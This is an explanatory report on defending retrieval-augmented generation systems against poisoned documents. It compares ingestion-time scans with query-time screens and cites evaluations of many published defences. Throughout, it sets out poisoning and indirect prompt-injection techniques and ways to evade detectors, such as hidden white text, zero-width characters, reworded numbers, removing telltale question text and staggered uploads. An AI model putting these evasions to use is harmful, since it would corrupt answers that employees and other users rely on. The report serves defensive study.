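# Scanning Documents at Ingestion or Screening Them at Query Time in Retrieval Systems

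## What are the two checks, and where does each sit in a retrieval system?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that software fetches from a document collection. Companies use it to let staff ask questions about internal manuals and policies. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues note in *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) that Google and Microsoft have been exploring it for web search. Much of RAG's appeal is that the collection can change without anyone retraining the model, but this is also a weakness, because a person who can change the collection can change the answers.

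A poisoned document is one that an attacker has planted or altered to make the system give an answer or take an action the attacker wants. Defenders have two obvious places to look for it. An ingestion scan examines a document when the system adds it to the search index or refreshes it there, before anyone has asked a question. A query-time screen examines the few passages the system has fetched for a particular question, before the model answers.

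### One document, from source to answer

When someone in a company's finance department uploads the travel policy as a PDF to a shared drive, software first extracts plain text from the file. That text may include things a person looking at the page would not notice, such as white lettering on a white background, comments and metadata. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions, roughly 70% of them in parts of the HTML that a browser does not display.

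Next the software cuts the text into chunks, the passages that it will index and retrieve as single units. The main setup in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), an evaluation of RAG defences, encodes passages at 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which would split the travel policy into about fifty chunks. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar texts have embeddings that are close together. A vector index stores the embeddings and makes them searchable.

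The ingestion scan belongs after extraction and before the index accepts a document. Pathak and Sharma (2026) describe such a gate in *Coverage Is Not Containment*. It sits at the interface where documents arrive and admits or quarantines each one before the system writes its embedding.

Weeks later an employee asks what the company pays for a hotel in Berlin. The embedding model converts the question too, and the retriever picks the k chunks whose embeddings are nearest to it, called the top-k. In *Prevented is Not Protected* k is five; in most of Pathak and Sharma's experiments it is ten. Software puts those chunks and the question into a prompt, and the model writes its answer. Following Arzanipour and colleagues, retrieval can be written as P = R(q, D) and the answer as y = G(q, P), where q is the question, D the whole collection, P the retrieved passages and G the language model. The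 ingestion scan protects D, while the query-time screen protects P by running after retrieval and before the model answers. *GuardRAG* (2026), for example, analyses the retrieved passages as a group at this point, without an extra call to a language model.

The defender has very different information at the two positions. At ingestion, the defender has the whole travel policy, all twelve pages in order, along with the account that uploaded it, the version it replaces and the rest of the collection for comparison. The defender can also keep a set of sample questions and measure how many of them would retrieve a new document. But the defender doesn't have the real question, or any record of how many people will ask it. Pathak and Sharma base their formal definition of ingestion-time defence on this missing information.

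A query-time screen has access to both the question and the passages retrieved to answer it. If four chunks give the Berlin limit as €150 and one gives €400, the screen can detect the conflict. But it receives only a fragment of the policy, without the other eleven pages, and it can identify who wrote the fragment only if someone stored that information with the chunk at ingestion.

### False facts and planted instructions

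The attacker can poison the travel policy by changing a fact, so that the hotel limit reads €400, or by adding text addressed to the model, such as an order to tell every employee to send their receipts to an outside address. The second method is indirect prompt injection, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines as an attack whose instructions sit in external content and later enter the prompt through the application's own logic. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between injected documents that serve as misleading evidence and those that carry instructions.

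An instruction usually leaves signs in the text that a scanner can look for, but a false fact may not. For example, "The limit is €400" is an ordinary sentence in a travel policy, and a scanner would need information from outside the document to tell that it is wrong.

Rai trained a small language model to read a question together with a retrieved passage and label the pair safe, suspicious or malicious. On 659 held-out test records, it caught 99.4% of the malicious passages and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe ones. But it flagged only 2 (0.7%) of 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a public benchmark of fabricated answers written in fluent prose. The same model had flagged 14.3% of them before training, so teaching it to recognise instructions seems to have made it worse at noticing fabricated answers. Rai treats such passages as outside the detector's scope and recommends a separate check on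 factual consistency, which seems fair. The 99.4% figure also calls for caution, since one generator produced both the training and the test data.

Planted instructions can be hard to recognise. "Delete all previous output" is harmless in a manual for a disk utility but hostile in the middle of a news item. Rai built 120 pairs of texts, each placing the same sentence in a harmless setting and a hostile one. His model judged both halves correctly for 75% of the pairs, against 54% for the best public detector he tried and 17.5% for a keyword filter. Even so, an ingestion scan can identify most planted instructions from the surrounding text, without the user's question. When Rai blanked out the question across the full test set, the share of attacks caught barely changed (98.7%), while false alarms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%.

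### The attacker

This report assumes an attacker who can insert or edit documents in the collection but cannot tamper with the language model, the embedding model or the index software. Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who controls web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets or code repositories that a system may later retrieve. Such access is realistic because, as Pathak and Sharma point out, working systems continuously take in public wikis, forums, customer tickets and user uploads. They also note that ten short passages are enough to fill the top 10 results, however large the collection grows.

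Arzanipour and colleagues formalise attacks that insert documents. The attacker adds a set of crafted documents to D without modifying the retriever or the generator, and the attack succeeds if the retriever returns at least one of them for some trigger question. The definition does not cover edits to existing documents, which may be harder to detect. In *Trustworthy RAG* (2026), a detector reliably found overtly injected poison but almost never found in-place edits, though each run had only 15 poisoned samples.

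Attackers who cannot alter the software may still know a lot about it. Pathak and Sharma assume an attacker with full knowledge of the embedding model, the gate, its threshold and even its sample questions. Many other studies test against an attacker who doesn't know a check exists, so a low attack success rate in those studies is weaker evidence that the check works.

### Measuring a check

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) sets out two conditions that an attack must meet: the system must retrieve the poisoned document (the retrieval condition), and the document must then significantly affect the answer (the generation condition). The formal definition from Arzanipour and colleagues includes only the retrieval condition. Most of the measures in use differ in which condition they count.

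Suppose a check receives 110 documents, 100 clean and 10 poisoned. Each poisoned document has its own target question, the question whose answer the attacker wants to change. The check flags 13 documents, 8 poisoned and 5 clean.

- **Miss rate** is the share of poisoned documents that get through: 2 of 10, or 20%. Many papers report the complement, recall, which is 80% here.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of clean documents that the check wrongly flags: 5 of 100, or 5%.
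- **Attack success rate** is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Somebody asks the ten target questions. One of the two missed documents never reaches the top-k; the other does, and the model repeats its claim. That is 1 of 10, or 10%.
- **AUROC** scores the ranking behind the flags. Most checks give each document a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold, and AUROC is the proportion of poisoned–clean pairs in which the poisoned document scores higher. There are 10 × 100 = 1,000 pairs. If the eight caught documents outscore every clean one, they win 800 pairs; if the two missed ones each outscore 75 clean documents, they win another 150. The AUROC is 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5.

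To catch all ten poisoned documents in this example, the defender would have to lower the threshold until it also flagged 25 of the 100 clean ones, even though the AUROC is 0.95.

Published figures need the same care. Attack success rate describes a whole system, so it can change when any part of the system does. In *DisarmRAG* (2025), the average success rate of earlier poisoning attacks fell from 82.3% to 22.3% once the language model had the kind of system prompt that real deployments use, which tells it to scrutinise what it retrieves. No scan or screen caused that drop. The rate also depends on how researchers decide that an attack worked. In *Architecture Matters* (2026), a judge model decides whether the response contains the attacker's answer or a clear paraphrase of it. Rai reports an attack success rate of 0.6%, but he states that this is only the share of attacks his detector failed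 to flag, which is a miss rate. Definitions of miss rate vary too. *Trustworthy RAG* counts a poisoned document as missed even if it never reached the top-k and so could have done no harm.

False-positive rates are probably the biggest obstacle to comparing the two placements, because one rate counts documents and the other counts questions. Pathak and Sharma set their gate's threshold on 5,000 clean documents, so a 1% rate there means that one clean document in a hundred stays out of the index. *Prevented is Not Protected* calibrates its detectors on 500 clean questions, so a 1% rate would mean that one clean question in a hundred is flagged. In that evaluation, the system declines to answer flagged questions, which defeats the attack but leaves the user without an answer.

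Finally, AUROC depends on which clean documents the tester picks. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier to separate coordinated batches of poison from clean uploads. Its AUROC was 1.00 when the clean uploads were batches of ordinary content, but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when they covered niche subjects and were placed where the poison would have to sit to pass the gate.

### Where the research has gone

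Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, selected 135 studies that first appeared between May 2020 and April 2026. They class 64 as mainly about attacks, 56 as mainly about defences and 15 as evaluations. They divide the pipeline into four places where an attacker can act and four matching layers where a defender can.

| Place in the pipeline | Attacks | Defences |
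|---|---|---|
| The document collection, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| After retrieval, in the prompt and the answer | 1 | 21 |
| Theft of private content, and protection against it | 16 | 19 |

Each study counts once, at the first point in the pipeline where its central attack or control acts. A substantial mechanism at a later point gets a secondary label, which the totals exclude. This rule places more attacks near the top of the table. A planted document that carries a command for the model counts as an attack before retrieval because the planting comes first, which is why only one attack remains in the third row. A filter on retrieved passages counts at retrieval, although the poison it removes went in earlier. The 42 against 4 split therefore partly reflects that poison enters early and that researchers have mostly tried to catch it late.

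Two of the four early defences concern provenance, a verifiable record of where a document came from and whether anyone has altered it. The other two trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible, which happens after the harm has occurred. Going by the survey's descriptions, none of the four checks the contents of an incoming document, so that row lacks the simplest form of ingestion scan. Tran and colleagues sort defences into retrieval, reranking, generation and traceback, with no group for ingestion. The five defences in *DenialRAG* (2026) also operate only once the poisoned document is in the collection, because the experiment begins at that point.

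These counts show where published work is concentrated, but not which placement works better. They are also imprecise. Experts chose 132 of the studies from 552 eligible works, looking for distinct contributions, and a citation search added the other three. Xu and colleagues warn against reading the totals as exact measurements of the field. Researchers may have passed over ingestion because experiments so often start from a collection that is already poisoned, or because the problem is hard there, and the counts can't show which. Xu and colleagues take the gap as a reason to work on admission, provenance and monitoring. Pathak and Sharma tested ingestion-time filtering against coordinated poisoning. Their strongest classifier caught 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, while a detector with access to the query traffic caught all of them, and they call ingestion-time filtering a dead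 end for that attack.

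## What can a scanner check before anyone has asked a question?

Defenders have built six kinds of check that can run before anyone has asked a question.

| Check | Input | Computation | Grounds for refusing or flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | The original file and the text extracted from it | The text a person would see on the rendered page | The extracted text contains more than the page shows |
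| Instruction classifier | Each chunk, ideally with the text around it | A score for how likely it is that the chunk gives orders to a model | The score passes a threshold |
| Duplicate and outlier tests | The document's embedding and those of existing documents | Similarity to neighbours, or distance from the usual pattern | Too similar, or too unusual |
| Provenance | The document, its signature and a list of accepted signing keys | Whether the signature is valid for this exact text | No valid signature |
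| Contradiction and corroboration | Claims in the document and claims in trusted documents | How many trusted sources agree | Trusted sources disagree |
| Probing | The document's embedding and a set of sample questions | The share of sample questions that would retrieve it | The share passes a threshold |

A document that fails can be refused outright, held for a person to look at, or admitted with the offending part removed.

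### Text that a reader cannot see

*Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a file that explains how to download a company's software. An attacker adds a second download link in white text on a white background. Readers see only the original link, but the software that extracts the text picks up both, so a chatbot answering from the file may send people to the attacker's site.

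The remedy in the guide is to index only visible text. Software converts the file to PDF and renders each page as an image, and a text-recognition service then reads the words from it. White text on a white background doesn't show in the image, so it never reaches the index, and neither do macros or embedded files. This method needs no threshold and no guess about anyone's intentions. But it loses pictures and diagrams, and the recognition service AWS uses reads printed text in only six languages.

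The AWS procedure discards hidden text without reporting it. A scanner that compared the extracted text with the recognised text would also reveal that someone had tried to hide something, which is useful to know about a supplier. It would have to allow for some differences, because document metadata, image descriptions for blind readers and ordinary recognition errors also make the two texts differ. Neither method deals well with visible text that nobody reads, such as a sentence in tiny grey type at the foot of page eleven, which may well survive because it is in the image.

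An attacker can get a suspicious word past a keyword filter by putting zero-width Unicode characters, which take up no space on the page, between its letters. Unicode also includes letters and digits from other alphabets that look like ordinary ones. Text normalisation removes the zero-width characters and replaces the lookalikes before any other check runs. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a defence for government question-answering systems that has two quite different versions. Version 1 specified cut-offs for hidden text, but the software Patil built and tested only stripped zero-width characters, so its results are little evidence of how well it would catch white type or tiny fonts. Patil cites a 74.4% success rate for PhantomText, an attack that uses hidden text against document-loading software.

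Attackers can also encode a message, for instance in base64, as a string of letters and digits that a language model may still be able to decode. AWS suggests running a language detector over the document, which should give a file written entirely in English a higher confidence score than one containing encoded strings. That probably works better for a file that is mostly encoded than for a twelve-page policy with one encoded line. Part numbers and program code would presumably lower the score too.

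### Text addressed to the model

To catch visible planted instructions, AWS suggests either fine-tuning a small language model such as BERT to classify documents or having a large language model check each incoming file for malicious or misleading content. It reports no error rates for either. It also warns that a general-purpose model is more open to attack because it hasn't been tuned to detect these attacks. The filtering model has to read the poisoned document, so an attacker can include instructions aimed at the filter too.

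The best available evidence for a classifier working without the question is Rai's test with the question blanked out, in which his model still caught nearly all the attacks but flagged 3.8% of safe passages. That rate is per passage, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the document. If the scanner flagged each of the travel policy's fifty or so clean chunks independently with probability 0.038, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.962^50, or about 86%. Errors within one document probably cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a gate that refused any document with a flagged chunk would still refuse a large share of long documents. Holding back only the flagged chunks would remove about two of the fifty, though one of them might contain the hotel rates.

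AWS describes attackers who study how a system splits documents so they can fit a planted instruction inside a single chunk. A scanner should therefore classify the same chunks that the index will store, with the surrounding text as context. If it cuts the text elsewhere, it may split the instruction in two and score both halves as harmless.

### Comparing a document with its neighbours

Poisoning attacks often insert several versions of the same claim, so a scanner could look for near-copies. In PoisonedRAG, the attack many defences are tested against, the released code starts every inserted passage with the target question, so the passages for one question share an opening sentence.

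Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested a duplicate filter that looks for exact copies and for pairs of passages with very similar embeddings. It missed 67.8% of PoisonedRAG's original passages and flagged 0.5% of clean ones. They then deleted only the target question from the start of each poisoned passage. The filter missed 98.9% of the shortened passages, although 93% of them still appeared in the results for their question. The repeated question therefore accounted for nearly everything the filter had caught, and an attacker can easily remove it.

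The filter ran on the ten passages retrieved for each question. At ingestion, it would compare each new document with the whole collection, where it could find more copies of the poisoned text but also more harmless duplicates, such as standard contract clauses.

An outlier test flags documents that are unlike the rest. The one in their study, DRS, finds the directions in which the embeddings of clean documents hardly vary, then flags any document that sits unusually far along those directions. Its threshold is the 99th percentile of clean scores, so it should flag 1% of clean documents, but it flagged 10.3% across the study's four collections. On PoisonedRAG's passages, it caught 14.6% of the poison and flagged 15.4% of the clean documents, which is no better than flagging at random. With the target question deleted, it caught 7.0% of the poison and flagged 16.4% of the clean documents.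 It did better on a medical collection, where it caught 30% of the poison and flagged 3.5% of the clean documents.

These results come from one re-implementation, which Kumar and Sahaym corrected after finding an error in their first attempt. They fitted the test on passages retrieved for only 20 questions, and a defender who fitted it on a whole collection might do better.

A more basic reason to doubt that embeddings can expose a false fact is that changing a single number in a passage can barely move its embedding. In version 2 of RAGShield, Patil tested this on passages written in the style of government documents. Changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between the old and new embeddings, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. A detector that flagged any drop in similarity larger than 0.05 would have flagged none of the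 174 pairs tested.

Patil attributes this to the way many embedding models average the vectors of a passage's tokens. If a number takes up t of a passage's n tokens, replacing it moves the average by at most (t/n) × B, where B is the largest change in any one token's vector. For a three-token number in a 128-token chunk, that is 2.3% of B. The formula doesn't include the size of the change in dollars. The proof is looser than Patil presents it, because embedding models compute each token's vector partly from the tokens around it, so a new number also shifts the other tokens' vectors a little. But the measurements agree with the conclusion, since a $50,000 change moved the embedding no further than a $1 change.

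A near-duplicate test would flag the altered passage because it is almost identical to the real one, but it would also flag next year's legitimate revision.

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines two measures in a detector called D1, the content check in a larger system for controlling how long unvetted documents stay searchable. One is the similarity between the embeddings of a document's first and second halves, which is high when a passage repeats itself. The other is the document's distance from the ten nearest documents in the collection, excluding any from the same source. D1 puts both numbers on a common scale, adds them and refuses the document if the total exceeds 1.3553. The researchers chose that threshold on one set of newsgroup posts and poisons, then kept it fixed for a separate test on 512 others.

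D1 caught 125 of 128 poisoned documents made with the recipe it was tuned on, in which the attacker repeats the target question and adds assertive filler. It caught 4 of 64 (6%) made with another recipe, which adds natural-looking cover text. It also refused 65 of 320 clean documents (20%), so for the cover-text attack a refusal was, if anything, mild evidence that the document was genuine.

Even against the poisoning recipe it handles best, D1 would refuse too many clean documents to be practical. If 10,000 documents arrived and 100 were poisoned with that recipe, D1 would stop about 98 of the poisoned documents but also refuse about 2,000 clean ones. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* presents D1 as specific to one recipe.

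### Signed provenance

A provenance check tests where a document came from rather than what it contains. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the text and signs it with a private key. When the document arrives, the scanner recomputes the fingerprint and uses the publisher's public key to confirm that the signature matches. If anyone has changed even one character of the text since the publisher signed it, the check fails.

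Provenance checks stop outsiders from inserting a forged policy, but they don't stop an insider who is entitled to sign. In version 2, Patil gives a short proof that insider attacks succeed exactly as often as they would with no gate, because an insider can change a number and sign the altered document with a valid key, and the gate will admit it. In version 1, Patil tested this on a collection of 500 passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. Insider attacks succeeded 8% of the time both with no defence and with provenance checks alone. Because a malicious document can carry a valid signature, *Bounded Provisional Visibility* always requires a content check as well as a provenance check.

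Version 1 also has a theorem about how much signatures help against attackers who cannot sign. It assumes that attack success shrinks in proportion to the share of unsigned documents in the collection, so the success rate is at most u × S₀, where u is that share and S₀ is the success rate with no defence. Signing 99% of the collection should then cut successful attacks by a factor of a hundred.

Pathak and Sharma's experiments test that assumption. For each target question, they added ten passages to a collection of 100,000 documents. Each passage consisted of the words of the question followed by an invented claim. The passages filled all ten places in the results, and the model repeated the invented claim for 88% of the target questions. It never did so without the planted passages. If the ten planted passages were the only unsigned ones, u would be about 0.01%, and so would the theorem's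 cap on the success rate. The observed rate is more than 8,000 times higher.

The risk to a question depends on the number of poisoned passages near it, not their proportion of the collection. A retriever returns the passages closest to the question, so 100,000 signed documents about other subjects don't protect the question under attack. Kumar and Sahaym cite PoisonedRAG for an attack success rate above 90% with five poisoned passages per question.

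Even if we read u more generously, as the chance that any one unsigned document gets past the gate, the theorem still fails because attackers can submit more than once. At a chance of 1% per document, an attacker who submits 100 documents gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

The bound is safe only when u is zero, which means that the gate refuses every unsigned document. Admitting unsigned documents with a lower trust score, or signing most of the collection and leaving the rest for later, doesn't make u zero. Refusing all unsigned documents gives protection that no test on a document's text or embedding can. Pathak and Sharma's proof that ingestion filters fail against coordinated poisoning covers only decisions made from the documents and a set of sample questions, so it doesn't apply to a check on identity. Such a check requires a working system of keys and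 identities, which Pathak and Sharma note is usually missing where content comes from wikis, forums and customer uploads.

### Agreement with trusted documents

Catching the insider requires testing whether the document is true, and the only evidence available at ingestion is other documents. Version 1 of RAGShield added checks for contradictions with trusted documents and for independent support, along with an outlier test. With everything switched on, the success rate of insider attacks fell to 0%, from 8% with provenance checks alone.

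The evidence for that result is limited. The attacks in the experiment succeeded only 8 to 13% of the time with no defence, far below the rates in the PoisonedRAG work, so the defence had little to remove. If all 200 questions counted, 8% would be 16 wrong answers. Patil compared the system with simulations of rival defences, not with the original software. Protection also declined once more than about 2% of the collection was already poisoned, or roughly ten passages out of 500. A contradiction check depends on the existing documents being right, and if the false claim is already among them, the next false document agrees with it.

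Version 2 has a narrower subject and a new subtitle, *Detecting Numerical Claim Manipulation in Government RAG Systems*. It keeps the comparison between sources and the signature check at ingestion, which now uses real cryptographic signatures instead of simulated ones. It drops the 500-passage experiment, the hidden-text step and the provenance theorem. Its tests of individual components don't include provenance, so the 8% figure for signatures alone comes only from version 1.

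The comparison currently covers only numbers. Pattern-matching software extracts claims from each incoming document in four parts: the thing described, a qualifier, a value and a unit. "The standard deduction for single filers is $15,500" becomes (standard deduction, single filer, 15,500, dollars). The software then checks the claim against a register built from other sources. If three sources give $15,000 and none gives $15,500, it marks the claim as suspicious and blocks the passage. If at least two other sources give a value and more than 80% of them agree with the document, it marks the claim as verified. If no other source mentions the deduction, it marks the claim as unverified rather than suspicious.

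Patil tested the register check on 2,742 passages from five publications of the IRS, the US tax authority, with 430 attacks that each altered a real dollar amount. The check caught all of them, while a baseline that used only embeddings let 81.6% through. This is the best result for any content check at ingestion against false facts. It makes sense that comparing $15,000 with $15,500 directly works better than comparing two nearly identical embeddings.

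But the attacks targeted only claims that the check could verify. The software found 199 distinct claims in the collection, and Patil built the attacks from the 86 that appeared in at least two passages. Two sections of the same publication could count as two sources, though they are only weakly independent because an attacker may be able to edit the whole publication. About three quarters of the passages contained no number that the software could extract, so the check would have missed any falsehood in them. The test also left the original passages in place alongside the altered ones, and documents edited in place are a harder case.

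The false-positive rate is also effectively unknown. Patil reports no false positives on 100 clean passages, but these came from a general Wikipedia-based benchmark and contained no government figures, so the comparison never ran. The extraction software makes mistakes that could produce false conflicts. In a small test, it extracted a $31,000 retirement contribution total as if it were a separate claim, alongside the basic limit of $23,500 and the catch-up amount of $7,500. If it recorded the total as the basic limit, a correct document would appear to contradict other documents.

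Patil also tested an attacker who knows how the extraction works. Of 139 attempts, 30.9% succeeded, each time because the software never found the altered number. Writing "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars", "$15.5K" or "103.3% of the prior year amount" worked every time. Patil argues that such phrasing also makes it harder for the language model to repeat the false figure, so the attacker gains less. That may be true of the percentage, which takes some arithmetic, but it seems doubtful for "$15.5K". Patil tested only one model in a full pipeline, a very small one, on eight questions.

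A scanner could catch the travel policy's €400 hotel limit if the expenses handbook and the finance department's summary both gave €150. But many company rules appear in only one place, so the scanner would have no other document to compare them with.

### Probing the index with sample questions

Some poisoned documents stand out because the system would retrieve them unusually often. A hub is a document whose embedding lies close to those of many unrelated questions. Hubs occur naturally in collections of embeddings, but an attacker can also make one. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala et al., 2026) cites an image search experiment in which a single hub built from 100 questions became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test questions.

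The gate that Pathak and Sharma attack checks whether each arriving document is a hub. The defender keeps n sample questions, called sentinels, and records how similar a document must be to each one to enter its top-k. For a new document d, the gate computes the hub rate h(d), the fraction of sentinels whose top-k d would enter, and admits d if h(d) is below a threshold. Pathak and Sharma used 5,570 sentinels.

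Habler and colleagues, most of them at Cisco, built an open-source scanner that applies the same idea to an existing index. It runs 10,000 sample queries, half of them embeddings of random documents and half the centres of document clusters, and can add real user questions if the defender has them. It retrieves the top 20 results for each query and counts how often each document appears, giving more weight to high positions. It then measures how far each count lies from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a document's count from that median. It uses medians because a few very large hubs would distort averages. The scanner adds other scores, such as how evenly a document's hits spread over unrelated topics, and ranks documents by the total.

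On two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with 10 planted hubs, 9 of the 10 were among the 10 highest-ranked items, and all 10 were among the top 20. On a text collection of similar size, all 5 planted hubs were the 5 highest-ranked items. A person would have had to review 0.1 to 0.4% of each collection to find every planted hub.

Habler and colleagues then ran the scanner on a million real web passages from MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, with no attacker present. Reviewing the top 0.1% would mean reading 1,000 clean passages. All of these scored below 10, while planted hubs had scored 13 to 17 in the earlier tests, so they suggest investigating only scores above 10. But they didn't test planted hubs in the million passages. The scores of 13 to 17 come from collections 200 times smaller and may not carry over. If the audit also used 10,000 queries with 20 results each, the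 results could include at most 200,000 passages. At least 800,000 would then never have appeared in any result, and the scan would have provided no evidence about them.

The scan can also miss hubs that target one subject. Habler and colleagues planted 10 hubs that each dominated a single topic, in a collection that also held 15 harmless hubs popular across all topics. The harmless hubs filled the top 10, so the scan caught none of the planted ones, despite an AUROC of 0.995. When they restricted the sample questions to the attacked topic, the scan found all ten. A defender would not normally know which topic that was, and scanning each topic separately would produce a list to review for each. Habler and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the scanner, and they leave checking documents during indexing for future work.

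An attacker who targets only one question doesn't need a hub. Pathak and Sharma tested a single document with the same embedding as the target question. The gate, set to refuse 1% of clean documents, admitted it for 50.6% of 10,200 questions. The rate was 60.9% for questions far from typical queries and 38.4% for central ones, because fewer sentinels lie near the outlying questions. For most of the questions where the gate refused the document, shifting its embedding slightly away from the centre of the query distribution got it admitted, and its similarity to the target question stayed at about 0.99.

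The defender can also check documents in batches. Pathak and Sharma added a test for batches of unusually similar documents, calibrated against ordinary bulk uploads on a single topic. It caught every batch of ten near-identical poisoned documents. They then made the ten documents less similar to each other, which got them past the test while keeping each close enough to the target question to be retrieved. A further test, for batches whose documents all appear in the results for the same sentinels, cut the attacker's documents in the top 10 from ten to an average of 4.5. Both tests assume that the ten documents arrive together, but an attacker could add them gradually from different accounts.

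## What can a screener tell once it knows the question?

A screener that knows the question has three kinds of evidence that an ingestion scan lacks. It can measure how closely each retrieved passage fits the question, check whether the passages agree with one another, and test how the model's answer changes when a passage is removed.

Suppose an attacker has planted five passages in the company's index, each giving the hotel limit in Berlin as €400. An employee asks what the company pays for a hotel in Berlin, and the retriever returns the five planted passages and five genuine ones. Two of the genuine passages, from the travel policy and the expenses handbook, give €150. The other three cover breakfast, booking and the Munich office, and give no figure for Berlin.

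The planted passages fit the question closely, because the attacker wrote them for it and may have copied the question into them. They also resemble each other far more than the genuine passages do. But agreement alone is a poor guide to the truth, because five of the seven passages that give a figure give the false one, €400. Removing any one passage also reveals little, because at least four copies of the false figure would remain and the model would probably still answer €400.

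All of this evidence can also make legitimate documents look suspicious. A genuine FAQ page headed with the employee's exact question would match it unusually well, and pages from five departments that had all copied the correct limit from the travel policy would look much like a coordinated attack.

### How closely a passage fits the question

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called RAGuard. It first retrieves N passages, more than the k the model will use, so that clean passages dilute the planted ones. It then splits each passage in half and computes the perplexity of each half, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. The paper's formula averages −log p over the words in the half, where p is the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it.

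RAGuard removes a passage if any one of these conditions holds:

- The difference in perplexity between the two halves falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of the differences found in a random sample of the collection.
- The higher of the two perplexities falls in the top 2.5% of the sample.
- The similarity between the passage's embedding and the question's embedding falls in the top 2.5%.

The model receives the best k passages that remain. If none remain, RAGuard retrieves a larger set and tries again.

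Only the similarity test needs the question. The perplexity tests compare a passage with a sample of the collection, so a defender could run them equally well at ingestion.

As published, the similarity test would put nearly every retrieved passage above its threshold, because the threshold marks the top 2.5% of the same random sample and a retriever returns only the few passages closest to the question. In Natural Questions, a standard collection of about 2.7 million texts, roughly 67,000 would exceed the threshold for any given question, including everything the retriever returned. The description probably leaves out a step. When Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented RAGuard, they set its thresholds using clean passages retrieved for other questions, which makes more sense.

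Cheng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on accuracy. Let ρ be the fraction of the collection that is poisoned and β the chance that a poisoned passage gets past all three filters. If ρβ is below ½, and the model answers correctly whenever most of its k passages are clean, then accuracy is at least 1 − exp(−ck), where c = ⅓(½ − ρβ)²ρβ. Since c is at most 1/162 (when ρβ is 1/6), the theorem never guarantees more than about 3% accuracy for five passages. The guarantee shrinks towards zero as poison becomes rarer, the opposite of what a defender would expect. Any case for RAGuard therefore has to come from experiments.

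### Poison that doesn't repeat the question

PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question at the start of each planted passage, and deleting that question was enough to defeat the duplicate filter. Kumar and Sahaym ran the same test on RAGuard and other query-time filters.

They used the passages released with the attack for Natural Questions, five for each target question, in a collection of 24,295 documents. Every defence judged the same ten candidates for each question, first with the question in the planted passages and then without it.

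When the attacker shortened the passages, RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. Its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, while its false-positive rate changed little, from 6.5% to 6.1%. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages, compared with 99% of the originals, so the attacker lost very little.

A different threshold would not have fixed the filter. With the threshold set to remove 5% of clean passages, RAGuard missed 21.6% of the original passages and 79.6% of the shortened ones. Deleting the question from a passage makes the passage less similar to the query and removes a possible jump in perplexity between the question and the statement that follows it. Either change could have hurt detection, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

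Kumar and Sahaym also tested a detector that only checks whether a passage contains the question word for word. It caught all the original poisoned passages and flagged 2.5% of clean ones, beating RAGuard on both measures. When the question was deleted from the poisoned passages, the detector missed 88.2% of them. A filter can therefore score almost perfectly on this benchmark without examining the false claim.

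Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning. Eight verifiably used poison that contained the target question. Another five used poison with a different giveaway, such as a fragment repeated up to ten times. In one of those five, the planted passages had 119–162 words while every clean passage had exactly 100, so word count alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations used neither kind of giveaway, and the published material for the other six was not enough to tell.

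Three of the 21 reported a test without the question, but gave only attack success rates at a single threshold. In two of them, the filter's performance collapsed. The third, TrustRAG, describes removing the question as its normal setting, although Kumar and Sahaym found no code for this in its released attack script.

### Whether the passages agree

TrustRAG and RAGDefender look for groups of passages that are too similar to each other. They use the question only indirectly, through the passages the retriever has gathered to answer it. A group of planted passages is much easier to find among these than among thousands of unrelated documents.

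TrustRAG's first stage converts the retrieved passages into embeddings, groups them with k-means, a standard clustering method, and removes passages that are too alike. The default version of the released code also compares short sequences of words. The decision depends on two cut-offs, 0.88 and 0.25, which don't adjust to the collection. In the Berlin example, this stage would probably group the five planted passages together and remove them, leaving the two that give €150. Kumar and Sahaym tested only this first stage, so their results don't describe the complete system.

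RAGDefender, from Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, first estimates how many passages are planted and then chooses which ones to remove. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. It clusters the passages into two groups.
2. It finds the five most important words in the retrieved set, using a score that favours words common in some passages and rare in others.
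3. It counts the passages that contain more than half of those words. If at most half the passages do, it takes the size of the smaller group as its estimate of the number planted. Otherwise it takes the size of the larger group.
4. With n as the estimate, it finds the n(n − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages (or one pair, if n is 1).
5. It gives each passage the sum of the squared similarities of the pairs it belongs to, and removes the n passages with the highest totals.

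In the Berlin example, clustering should produce two groups of five, so n is five whichever group RAGDefender picks. The ten most similar pairs are then the ten pairs that the planted passages can form. On the MS MARCO collection, Kim and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between clean ones. At 0.976, each planted passage would score 4 × 0.976², or about 3.8, and each genuine passage would score zero, so RAGDefender would remove the five planted passages.

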